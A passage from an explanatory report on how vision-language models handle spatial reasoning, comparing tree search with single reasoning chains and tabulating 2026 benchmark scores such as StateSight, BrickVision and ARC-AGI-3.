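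ViGoRL gives a more controlled measurement. On V\* Bench, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 74.2%, ViGoRL without cropping 79.1%, and ViGoRL with cropping 81.2%. The cropping version received a bonus during training for each new place it looked at, and without that bonus it scored 78.0%. The margins of error are about 3 points, so the differences among the three ViGoRL scores are uncertain. The bonus is meant to train the model to explore several options, which a tree program does by requiring several candidates.

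OpenAI lists three weaknesses of its models: they make redundant crops, they still misread images, and they may reason differently on each try, sometimes wrongly. Voting over several tries could reduce the third weakness. A failed tool call would end only one branch of a tree search, but it can ruin an entire single chain, as Ma and colleagues found with ViLASR, a model that draws boxes and lines as it reasons.

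### What newer models score

Several tests from 2026 show roughly how well recent models handle spatial structure without an external search tree, but none repeats the navigation and tiling tasks on which search helped GPT-4o.

In *StateSight*, Lin (2026) gave models three kinds of puzzle with exact answers: finding the opposite face on an unfolded cube, counting the cubes in a tower where some are hidden, and counting connected regions in a grid. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* used objects made of coloured blocks, and *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) used a task from the SpatialViz benchmark. Yan and colleagues built BrickVision, in which a model compares unlabelled piles of toy bricks.

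| Test | Model | Accuracy | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite face of a cube | GPT-5.5 | 59.3 | 80.8 |
| Cubes in a tower | GPT-5.5 | 33.3 | 68.8 |
| Connected regions | GPT-5.5 | 28.3 | 64.3 |
| SpatialViz task | GPT-5.2 | 50.0 | 79.2 |
| Coloured blocks, average of 13 tasks | Gemini 3 Flash | 51.5 | 70.0 |
| Blocks of every colour, all counts right | Best of 16 models | 7.2 | 93.3 |
| BrickVision | GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.9 | – |
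| BrickVision | Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.1 | – |
| BrickVision | GPT-6 Astra | 68.7 | – |

A short program could count the connected regions exactly once it had the grid, so an executor might help there more than further reasoning. Longer reasoning does not reliably help. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, the study of coloured blocks, larger reasoning budgets lowered open-weight models' scores on counting blocks and on matching an object to its flat projections, and misreadings often persisted through the reasoning.

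The difference in score between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on BrickVision is larger than almost any gain from search in the earlier sections. Astra's performance still varies widely by task. It scored 90.0% at finding the piece that matches an outline but 25.2% at counting particular bricks.

OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games played on a grid, and used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The player must work out the rules by acting, and the game returns the true result of each action, as an executor does. These results are strong evidence that a current model can learn from exact feedback as it plays, but weaker evidence about single chains, because the model is closed and outsiders cannot tell from its score whether the provider ran one attempt or several.

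### Feedback, cost and early commitment

A chain can therefore get exact feedback, just as a tree can, if it can call an executor. VisuoThink's chain could do so without search.

The tree program, however, forces the model to produce alternatives before it chooses one. Without it, a model may never do so, as Qian and colleagues saw when they gave models a simulator. Misreading the image early is especially risky because the model then builds on its own false sentence, and nothing prompts it to go back. Some frontier models recheck the image, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

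A tree also keeps failed pictures out of the context, while a chain accumulates them.

Searching inside a single chain takes less computation per question than an outside search, which needs extra model calls every time. In *Faithful GRPO*, the teacher runs at most 288,000 rollouts for the 6,000 training questions, and after that each new question needs one chain and no scorer. A program can still sample several chains and take a vote when a question is worth the extra computation.
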